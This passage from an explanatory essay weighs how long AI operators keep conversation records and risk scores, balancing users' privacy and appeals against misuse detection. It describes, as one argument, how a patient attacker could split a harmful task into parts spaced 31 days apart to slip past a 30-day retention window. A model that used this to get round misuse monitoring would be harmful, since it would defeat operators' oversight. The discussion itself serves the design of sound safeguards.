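The main argument for keeping records longer is that patient attackers can wait for short-lived ones to expire. A user who spaces three parts of a task 31 days apart finishes in 62 days, and a 30-day record never contains more than one part. Records also help innocent users, because those who appeal a ban need the operator to have kept the conversation that led to it.

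But nearly all the people in such a record have done nothing wrong. They may have asked a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a divorce, and the longer a company keeps the text, the more a leak, a curious employee or a court order can expose. People who know about the record may also avoid asking for help they need.

Mistakes also last longer. Under its maximum retention periods, Anthropic can keep a safety score for five years after deleting the conversation it came from. Nobody could then reread the conversation to check whether the score was a false alarm.

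An operator can keep less than the full text. Chen and colleagues stored each picture as a short list of numbers, partly because keeping users' pictures for longer than necessary is a privacy risk. Magnet needs to keep only its lists of components. These are much smaller than transcripts, but an entry showing that someone once received information about explosives is still sensitive. Without the original conversation, that person can't show that the information was for a chemistry class.

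How long a developer keeps a record should therefore depend on the harm the record could prevent. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to keep the relevant components of the risk score for a year or more, if it also keeps the passages that produced them and has a person read those passages before banning anyone. A risk score that expires after a day is enough for the lead bot, because the worst likely outcome there is an absurd promise or some free programming help.
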